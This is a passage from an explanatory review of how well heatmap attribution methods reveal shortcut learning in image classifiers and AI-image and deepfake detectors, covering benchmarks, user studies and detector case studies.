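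This ratio was about 2 for test images with the watermark and about 1 for those without it, regardless of the training set. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed during training explained only 2% or 3%. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks. A bright watermark on one of these maps is therefore poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

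Some maps that highlight the watermark could still be faithful. A network trained on the evenly distributed watermark may have to subtract it to recognize the animal, and an unfamiliar watermark can change the score of a network trained without one. The study compares the maps with how each network was trained, not with how much the watermark changed its score, so it cannot separate these cases from real errors.

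Another of its experiments is harder to explain in this way. The researchers reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. So did Integrated Gradients for two of the three training sets. A likely reason, at least for Integrated Gradients, is that it multiplies by the difference between a pixel and the baseline. If the baseline stays at zero, reversing the code changes it from black to white, so the difference becomes largest for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The study tested five methods, but not Grad-CAM, occlusion or the plain gradient, so its results may not hold for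 those.

### Which answer counts as right

The best method differed between studies. SHAP did best on the planted artefacts, ahead of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did best on the pasted objects, but SHAP was not tested there. PatternLocal did best on most of the small shapes, and Integrated Gradients did best on whole maps of the artificial lesions. The studies used different networks, sets of methods and metrics, which could explain much of the disagreement.

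The tests also define the right answer differently. BAM and FunnyBirds define it as what the network depends on. XAI-TRIS defines it as the pixels that carry information about the label, so a method loses points for highlighting background pixels even when the network uses them to cancel noise. A low score on smoothed noise therefore doesn't show that a map is unfaithful to the network, and PatternLocal's lower false-positive rate doesn't show that its maps are more faithful. As with the choice of map, the better test depends on whether the user wants to learn about the label or the model.

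Even the planted region is usually only an upper limit on what the network uses, because a network may recognise an L from two of its four blocks. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore argue that tests should penalise heatmaps more for marking pixels outside the region than for missing pixels inside it. Their measure of importance outside the lesions does this, but the earth mover's distance, which they used for tuning, also penalises missed pixels.

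### From planted cues to photographs

Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for real images, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. This is plausible for errors such as marking a dog that has no effect on the output. It is less convincing when the failure comes from something specific to the test, such as lesions smaller than a superpixel. Success can also depend on the test. Edge detectors, which don't use the network at all, did well on moving shapes with sharp outlines but put nearly all their importance outside the soft-edged lesions.

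PatternLocal may have particular difficulty with ordinary photographs. It compares the same feature across many training images, which makes sense for brain scans taken from a standard angle. But the top left corner might show sky in one holiday photo and a face in the next.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of artificial images can only partly validate a method, since no set of them covers all real conditions, but that they are very useful for finding counterexamples. Running the test on the data in question can narrow this gap. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train networks that must rely on a known feature and test the planned attribution method on them. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and its own type of network by reassigning the labels and adding a time stamp. If the heatmaps didn't highlight the stamp, the hospital would have good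 reason not to rely on them to find unknown stamps. If they did, it would still need to repeat the test with fainter marks and check that the heatmaps don't highlight the stamp when a network ignores it.

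## Do heatmaps help people find a model's faults?

Heatmaps have helped people find real faults, mostly visible ones that anyone would recognise as faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training data, the Pascal VOC photographs, had this tag near the edge, and on those pictures the heatmap was bright on the tag. The classifier stopped labelling the pictures "horse" when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

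### Sorting many heatmaps

Someone who looks at heatmaps one by one can easily miss such a fault. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, there is about an 11% chance that ten randomly chosen pictures will include none with a tag, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. If only 2% have one, a viewer needs to look at 149 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing an example. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that the other heatmaps can look perfectly valid, because many images don't contain the misleading cue.

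Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore devised SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect each group instead of each map. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks the maps to a coarse grid by adding up neighbouring values. It then measures how similar each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is, for example with

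$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The program keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours. To find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, it calculates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $S$ contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each map's total similarity to the others.

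Suppose two of four maps highlight a tag and the other two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, which is two here. Real groups are never completely separate, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. The eigenvectors also give each map a short list of coordinates that a clustering program can use. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots these coordinates in two dimensions so people can look for clusters by eye.

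SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the horse pictures. In one group the maps marked the horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Some of the researchers had already noticed the tag in 2016 while looking at individual heatmaps, so this was a demonstration on a known fault.

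It was also a favourable case. The tag was small and had sharp edges, and its position varied little, so the maps that marked it resembled one another. Nobody needed special knowledge to see that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. The researchers could test their suspicion in a few minutes by editing the pictures.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In 2022, Adebayo, who also led the work on scrambling tests, and colleagues studied a harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to a person who doesn't know which one to look for. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background that went with one of the classes in the training data. They made sure that the networks relied on this shortcut, and trained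 other networks on clean images for comparison.

A person checking a model may only have images without the artefact that a faulty network uses as a shortcut. The researchers therefore compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on such images. If the maps look alike, they give the viewer no reason to suspect the faulty network. The researchers also tested networks that had never learned to use the artefact on images that contained it, because a map that highlights the artefact anyway gives a false alarm.

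The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the shortcut in advance, especially when it was the blurred background. Heatmaps also falsely indicated that sound networks depended on the artefacts. This agrees with the later experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not training had made it informative. The 2022 study also tested explanations based on concepts chosen by people and explanations that list influential training images, but neither kind solved the problem.

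A more faithful method would not fully solve the problem with blur. If a network recognises a breed of dog by the blurred background in its photos, a correct heatmap highlights the background, but the viewer could suspect the lawn, the colour or the lighting rather than the blur.

### Do the maps help people predict the model?

User studies test the same question on people who view the heatmaps. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reasoned that a person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 of them passed the checks for the three main experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw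 them during the test, so the maps could not reveal the answers.

The score compares people who had seen heatmaps with people who had not:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{share of the model's answers predicted after studying with maps}}{\text{share predicted after studying without maps}}$$

The table gives this ratio over all three rounds. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the answers participants saw were wrong.

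| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for the huskies. After the last round, people who had studied its maps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but Grad-CAM did not. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

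To look for a reason, Colin and colleagues measured the maps' faithfulness with the deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relation to usefulness. This is evidence against using deletion scores to predict which maps will help people. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because a deletion score also depends on how the model reacts to damaged images. The complexity of the maps did not explain the result for the foxes either.

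They found a stronger relation with how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heatmap shows which regions the model uses, but not which features of those regions matter. Knowing the region is enough if the model relies on the snow behind the animal. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. This explanation also fits the blurred backgrounds, but it rests on three tasks that differed in many other ways.

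People who can predict a model's output may still not know when to distrust it. In 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this with HIVE, a set of experiments in which nearly 1,000 people used explanations from Grad-CAM and three kinds of model designed to be easier to interpret. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they chose between four possible answers, each with its own explanation. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and were not distinct enough to show which predictions were correct. For heatmaps, a likely reason is that the maps for different bird species all mark the same bird in the photo, so the map for a wrong species looks reasonable.

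*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared what people feel about a map, what they can do with it, and how it scores on metrics. Each of the 166 participants in the analysis saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Most had a degree in information or communication technology. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

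| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Metrics on which the method scored best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, though its lead was small. When they judged single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation scored best overall on the metrics, and its maps hardly change when a tester scrambles most of the network. Metrics often give conflicting rankings, but here the method with the best overall scores also differed from the one that helped people most.

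The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show that any of the maps helped. Participants were more confident than their results justified. After two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, yet they misjudged more than a third of the photographs, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates of accuracy for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. These relations are uncertain because there were only twelve classes, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes.

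### Testing a suspicion on a whole dataset

Recent work tries to replace a viewer's impression of a few heatmaps with a statistical test on many. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for testing a specific suspicion, for example that a model for recognising blond hair relies on signs of gender. OSCAR compares three networks: the suspected one, one trained to recognise gender, and one trained to recognise blond hair on data in which hair colour and gender are roughly balanced.

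The program divides every heatmap into the same regions, ranks them by average importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all the test images. If the suspect network relies on gender, its ranking should resemble that of the gender network. Some resemblance is bound to occur because all three networks look at faces. OSCAR removes the part that the balanced network can explain by using a partial correlation:

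$$\rho_{SG \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{SG} - \rho_{SB}\,\rho_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{SB}^2)(1 - \rho_{GB}^2)}}$$

$S$, $G$ and $B$ stand for the rankings of the suspect, gender and balanced networks. Suppose $S$ and $G$ have a correlation of 0.64, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with $B$. The numerator is then $0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0$, so the resemblance between $S$ and $G$ is no evidence of a shortcut. If the correlation between $S$ and $B$ were 0.3 instead, the result would be 0.70.

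Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 faces in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. The partial correlation was 0.96. It fell as they added more exceptions, and became negative when the groups were nearly balanced. A simpler test would have missed the difference, because a small classifier could read gender from the internal activations of the biased and balanced networks almost equally well. That result shows only that the activations contained information about gender, not that the network used it to classify hair colour.

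The researchers then used the maps to weaken the suspicious regions inside the biased network and strengthen the others. The network's accuracy on the group where it did worst rose from 21% to 75%. When they shuffled the positions of the same adjustments, that accuracy stayed at 21% on average. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that changing those particular regions affects the fault. The gain was smaller for a second network design, and the method had little effect on chest X-rays.

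OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute and images that are roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the face. With those labels, a developer can detect the fault without a heatmap by comparing the model's accuracy on blond men and blond women, so OSCAR's main contribution is to show where the misleading cue may be. Its p-values also warrant caution because they come from shuffling the regions as if these were independent, whereas neighbouring regions of a smooth Grad-CAM map have similar values.

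### Several shortcuts in one dataset

An average over all images can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore make the three-network comparison for each image and sort the results into groups. In one group of faces, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, so the group pointed to blond men, the combination that was rare in training.

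They used half of the test images to estimate the error rate of each group, then selected the riskiest 20% of the other half. This fifth contained well over 20% of the errors for all five datasets and both types of network. A reviewer with little time could therefore start with these images. The first half needs correct labels, though, since estimating the error rates requires knowing which predictions were wrong.

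The evidence that heatmaps show where the shortcut is located is less clear. If the marked regions contain the shortcut, covering them should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Masks based on the group maps narrowed the gap in only three of ten combinations of dataset and network. Covering the regions linked to the real task usually did much more harm than covering random regions, so those maps did mark something the networks needed. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions narrowed the gap in all ten combinations, though sometimes by very little.

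The maps are also easy to misread. A region's value is the product of two deviations, one for the suspect network and one for the attribute network. If both networks rank a region lower than expected, for example with deviations of −1.5 and −1.2, the product is +1.8. The region then counts as evidence of a shared shortcut, even though both networks give it less importance than expected. Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore warn against reading a positive value as the importance of a region to the model.

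### Repeating SpRAy under harder conditions

SpRAy doesn't require users to name a suspected fault first, which makes it more useful for finding unknown faults. Delzer and Bender tested it in April 2026 on nine small datasets with strong shortcuts. Most had 1,000 images, with ten images for each combination that contradicted the shortcut. One task was to recognise smiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The network was right on 94% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51% of a balanced test set.

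SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. On the watermarked faces, only six of the 30 images it placed in the group "not smiling, bold watermark" belonged there. Watermarks had been a prominent example of SpRAy's success, but this one was on every picture and varied only in transparency. For four of the nine datasets, including both in which gender was the shortcut for hair colour, the researchers could not get usable groups.

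Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They had to try many settings, including which network layer to compute the maps from. They already knew the right groups, and doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably lead to better groups. It seemed to matter more that maps within a group were consistent and differed from those in other groups.

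In some of its failures, SpRAy may have discovered shortcuts that nobody planted. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and it often grouped face images by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for the planted shortcuts, but a developer looking for unknown faults would want to know about the black bar. The study had no labels for the new cues, so it could not establish whether the networks relied on them.

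A study of sound recordings shows how a program might also name the cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, cut out the moments that most affected a classifier's answer, had six AI models describe them, and used a language model to collect the recurring descriptions. In four of five test cases, the classifier did significantly worse when a sound that had accompanied the target in training was missing, which showed that it had learned a shortcut. The program named three of these four shortcuts, such as laughter for a classifier meant to recognise applause. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". In the fifth case the classifier had not learned the shortcut, and the program did not report one. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody knows whether the approach would work as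 well on photographs.

### Suggesting, confirming and ruling out a fault

How good a heatmap has to be depends on whether someone wants to find a possible fault, confirm a suspected one or show that there is none. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose 30% of models have a serious shortcut, and that inspecting heatmaps raises suspicion about half of the faulty models and a fifth of the sound ones. The probability of a fault after a suspicious result, and after a clean one, is then

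$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.52, \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.21$$

A suspicious map is a good reason to investigate, even though almost half of such maps are false alarms. A clean result only lowers the probability that the model is faulty from 30% to 21%. If the inspection caught 95% of faulty models, a clean result would lower that probability to under 3%. But developers can measure the detection rate only for shortcuts they have thought of planting, and the rate was poor for the blurred backgrounds and for gender.

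Confirming a suspicion takes a further experiment, such as removing the tag from the horse pictures or comparing accuracy on images with and without it. The same experiment can help rule out that fault. If a developer removes the tag from 300 randomly chosen pictures and no prediction changes, the tag probably determines fewer than 1% of such predictions, at the usual 95% confidence level, but this result wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on the hurdles.

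## Can a heatmap back up a verdict that a photograph is fake?

On present evidence, a heatmap alone cannot justify a verdict that a photograph is fake. A detector may respond to a trace that covers the whole picture, and the trace may have nothing to do with AI. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, which studied photographs from marketplace reviews. Buyers can use these photographs to help get refunds, and image generators have made them almost free to forge. A detector returns only a probability, which gives a customer nothing to dispute on appeal, so the researchers tested whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for the verdict.

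### A detector that recognised file formats

The dataset contained 169,751 real review photographs and 16,776 synthetic ones made with ten image generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test images. The best model scored 0.9999 on the test images, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots the share of flagged images that are fake against the share of fakes that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.09 here, the share of fakes in the test set.

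The hosting service had converted the real photographs to WebP, while the synthetic images were JPEG files. When the researchers converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Most of the near-perfect result had come from telling the formats apart. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, which suggests that it doesn't ruin the images, although none of the five scored above 0.30 before the conversion.

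The researchers first tried to fix this by converting the synthetic training images to WebP too. The retrained model scored 0.9976 on test images converted the same way, but it detected only 24.7% of the synthetic images in their original JPEG format. It had learned to recognise files from the researchers' own conversion program. In a small manual check, it labelled every such file as fake, including real photographs.

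Putting real and synthetic images through the same final conversion raised the score on files in their original formats by 0.176 on average, and the detector the researchers finally selected scored 0.892. But file format still affects its verdicts. When the researchers saved 3,000 test images in eight ways, the verdict on 33% of them switched between "real" and "fake" at least once.

### A cue with no location

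A heatmap is a poor tool for finding a fault like this. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a photograph of 1,200 by 800 pixels has 15,000 blocks, all of which can carry traces of the compression. Suppose a detector's score is the average strength $t_i$ of such a trace over $n$ equal patches:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

Removing the trace from patch $i$ lowers the score by $t_i/n$. If the trace is equally strong everywhere, every patch has the same importance, and the correct heatmap is a single colour. Deleting any quarter of the picture then lowers the score by a quarter, so no map can do better than a random one in a deletion test.

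The display can hide this. Software often stretches a map's values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, give the usual formula:

$$M' = \frac{M - \min(M)}{\max(M) - \min(M)}$$

Rescaling a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 turns patch values of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 into 0, 0.5 and 1. A 2% difference then fills the whole colour scale, and a viewer sees a bright region even though the patches have almost the same value.

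Even when someone has edited only part of a photograph, the detector's cue may lie outside that part. Many AI editing tools compress the whole picture into a short code, change part of the code, and redraw the whole picture from it. This loses some fine detail, such as camera noise, in areas the user never touched. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu separated this side effect from the edit itself. The table shows how often one detector labelled different versions of a photograph as fake.

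| Version of the photograph | Labelled fake (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 |
| Compressed and redrawn, without an edit | 91 |
| Edited with AI | 89 |
| Edited, then original pixels put back inside the edited region | 88 |
| Edited, then original pixels put back everywhere else | 11 |

The detector responded to the redrawn background and hardly to the edit. Two commercial detection services had the same weakness. Their accuracy fell from over 90% to about 55% when the researchers restored the original background. A faithful heatmap for such a detector would mark the unedited parts of the photograph, which a moderator would take for a mistake.

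A heatmap's overlap with the edited region can also stay about the same when the detector fails. Nebioglu and colleagues trained an EfficientNet convolutional network on ordinary AI edits. When they restored the backgrounds, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 56.7%, but the overlap between its Grad-CAM maps and the edited regions barely changed, from 0.466 to 0.476. If this score averages the overlap for the edited region and the background, as such scores often do, even a blank map would get about 0.43, because the edits covered 14% of the image on average.

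Heatmaps are commonly used to check whether a forgery detector relies on shortcuts such as compression artefacts, but they may not show this reliably. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) used Grad-CAM and LIME for this check, and both methods highlighted facial areas where manipulation tends to leave traces. Compression leaves traces on the face too, so a highlighted mouth or eye cannot rule out the shortcut. Converting the files and running the detector again is a more direct test.

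### Which maps beat a random one

Kuturin and colleagues then tested heatmaps on their selected detector. Their rule was that deleting the region a map highlights must move the score more than deleting the region a trivial control highlights. For the deletion test, the control was a random map. They used 200 real photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated ones, and blurred the regions in order of importance. For each image $i$ they subtracted the random map's result from that of the map under test:

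$$\bar A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{AOPC}_i(\text{map}) - \mathrm{AOPC}_i(\text{random})\big]$$

AOPC is the average fall in the score during deletion. They rescaled it using the difference between the scores of the intact and fully blurred images. Comparing two maps on the same image removes much of the variation caused by the image. To estimate how much the average could vary by chance, they resampled their images 2,000 times and recalculated it each time. A map passed if the 95% interval was entirely above zero.

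The table shows nine of the fifteen attribution methods and the trivial controls. The region ensemble is the researchers' own method and combines three superpixel-based maps. The last column is the share of edited photographs in which the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the edited region.

| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated photographs | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
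| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | too few maps |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.440 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | 0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) | 0.300 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) | 0.170 |
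| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) | 0.080 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.098 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) | 0.205 |
| Central blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.560 |
| Edge drawing | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.650 |
| Random | – | – | 0.075 |

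Of the seventeen maps compared with the random one, including the blob and the edge drawing, twelve passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. Chance doesn't explain this, because we would expect only about one pass in the 34 comparisons if no map were better than random. No map could have passed if the detector's response were perfectly even across the picture, as it is in the formula for $S$, so the response must vary at least a little.

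Grad-CAM and its two relatives were the only attribution methods that failed on the edited photographs. This matters because papers on forgery detection often use Grad-CAM. The result doesn't prove that Grad-CAM fails on all detectors, because this one uses a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM has to be adapted for transformers. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the transformer for breast scans.

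Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, as the result for attention rollout shows. The detector consists of a general-purpose image encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and a small network that they trained to turn the encoder's output into a verdict. Rollout uses only the encoder's attention weights, so it would produce the same map if they had trained the small network to recognise cats. Yet it came third on both sets of photographs. A map can therefore pick out regions that affect the score without showing what the detector uses to tell fake photographs from real ones.

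The random map was also fairly easy to beat on the edited photographs. The central blob beat it by an estimated 0.037, though the interval was wide. Two of the twelve maps that passed beat the random map by only 0.045 and 0.051, hardly more than the blob did. Kuturin and colleagues describe their rule as necessary but not sufficient, and say they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation.

### An edge drawing wins the pointing game

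A moderator would probably want the map to show which part of the photograph is fake. Among the ranked methods, an edge drawing did this best, with its brightest point inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs. RISE reached 80%, but the researchers didn't rank it because only five of its 200 maps contained any positive values. The edge drawing doesn't use the detector, and it may have located the edits well because they tended to be prominent objects near the centre. It had no clear advantage in the deletion test.

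Another metric ranks all the pixels by their value on the map and measures how well that ranking places edited pixels above unedited ones. The region ensemble scored 0.466, the central blob 0.462 and the random map 0.170. The blob scored higher than the ensemble on the eight largest edits (0.925 against 0.743) but lower on 58 small ones (0.290 against 0.336). Small edits are harder and more realistic, so an average over all sizes makes the blob look more useful than it would be in practice.

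The outlines used to score the maps were also unreliable. They marked the region that an editing tool was supposed to change, but one of the tools often changed other parts of the image. For half of that tool's images, more than about a third of the altered area lay outside the outline. A map could therefore lose points for correctly marking those changes.

More importantly, the detector labelled only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake, so for the other 125 a map had no verdict of "fake" to support. When the researchers gave each missed photograph a score of zero, the ensemble's score fell from 0.466 to 0.200. They would show the ensemble's map next to the verdict, but they call it a way to locate edits, not an explanation.

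### The same maps on an earlier detector

The results were very different for the detector from the first repair, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map had a clear advantage over the random one on these photographs, but the maps weren't necessarily worse. Attention rollout's estimated advantage was 0.24, higher than on the selected detector, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.56. The interval is probably so wide because the score hardly changed whatever the researchers blurred, so rescaling magnified small fluctuations. Kuturin and colleagues call the ranking of maps a property of the detector, but their data mainly show that a ranking is hard to measure when a detector's score barely changes with the image.

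On the same detector, filling the deleted regions with the average colour instead of blur reversed the result for the superpixel methods. One method's advantage went from −0.755 to 2.359. But the interval for the second figure ran from −0.15 to 6.56, a few images dominated the average, and the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images. Neither number is good evidence for or against the method.

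The researchers did not repeat this check on the selected detector, although their own standard requires more than one replacement. Occlusion and the region ensemble also use blur to compute their maps, which gives them an advantage when the test uses blur. Rollout did nearly as well without using blur, so this advantage can't fully explain the good results. The intervals in the table may be too narrow because some of the edited photographs share a background and the calculation treats them as independent.

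### Attacking the highlighted region

Blur and flat colours can distort a face and make a detector behave unpredictably, so Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) added noise instead in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*. They divided images of manipulated faces into about 50 segments and took the one, two or three that each heatmap ranked highest. A program then searched for faint noise in those segments that would make the detector classify the image as real. They rated heatmaps higher the more often this search succeeded.

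The detector recognised 97.8% of one type of face swap. After the attack on the top three segments, its accuracy fell to 24.5% when the segments were chosen using LIME, 45.0% with SHAP, 57.1% with Grad-CAM++ and 68.6% with RISE. LIME also did best in most of the other comparisons. The test's design favoured LIME somewhat, because LIME scored the segments directly, while the researchers had to average the other maps over them.

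The results show that noise in LIME's segments fooled this detector more easily than noise in the others. They don't show how much better LIME was than choosing segments at random, because the study had no such control. The attack also measures something other than what the detector relied on. In a linear detector with weights $w_i$, noise of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can lower the score through region $R$ by

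$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in R} |w_i|$$

while the region's contribution to the original score is $\sum_{i \in R} w_i x_i$. Take two pixels with brightness 0.5 and weights of 1 and −1. Together they contribute nothing, but noise can darken the first and brighten the second, lowering the score by $2\varepsilon$. A region can be an easy target without having contributed to the verdict.

The ranking also depended on which photograph the heatmap explained. In an older version of the test, by Gowrisankar and Thing, the heatmap explains the real original, and the attack targets the same regions in the fake. In the version by Tsigos and colleagues, the heatmap explains the fake itself. When they ran both versions on the same images, LIME reduced accuracy most for all four types of manipulation in the newer version, while a method called SOBOL did so for three of the four in the older one. The newer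 version fits an appeal better, since a moderator has to defend a verdict about the fake.

Other studies compare heatmaps with the manipulated area. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) creates videos in which only the eyes, nose or mouth are fake and measures the share of the heatmap inside that area. The paper assumes that a well-trained detector relies on the manipulated area, but the experiments with restored backgrounds show that a detector can be very accurate without relying on it.

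*A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that in 82% of correctly classified fakes, a Grad-CAM map or a second, forensic map "overlapped meaningfully" with the manipulated region. Counting a match from either map makes a high percentage easier to reach. If each map overlapped in 58% of the images, independently of the other, at least one would overlap in 82%, since $1 - 0.42^2 \approx 0.82$. A map that simply highlighted the center of every image might also overlap often, because manipulated faces are usually there.

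Poletti and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods by how well their maps matched the places where 100 people thought they saw traces of AI. They say that this measures plausibility, and they consider faithfulness already established by the papers that introduced the methods. But several of the 16, including Grad-CAM and EigenCAM, have highlighted a part of the image that the network was built to ignore.

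### People who see the maps

Kuturin and colleagues did not study moderators, so their results don't show whether a heatmap would help a moderator decide an appeal. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), in which 1,560 members of the public judged faces. Showing them the detector's verdict without a heatmap made them better at recognising synthetic faces, but showing them heatmaps did not.

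A later study of 381 UK residents, *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), had a more favourable result. Visual explanations significantly increased both participants' accuracy and their trust in the detector. But participants often followed the AI when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right, and the explanations did not correct this. Appeals are meant to catch wrong verdicts, so a heatmap that makes moderators trust the detector more could defeat that purpose even if they decide more cases correctly overall.

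## Can a heatmap show that a medical or autonomous system works for the right reasons?

Heatmaps have led researchers to real faults in medical classifiers, but a map that looks right is not enough to show that a system works for the right reasons. In the best-documented cases, the proof came from changing the images or testing the system in a new setting.

### Radiologists' outlines

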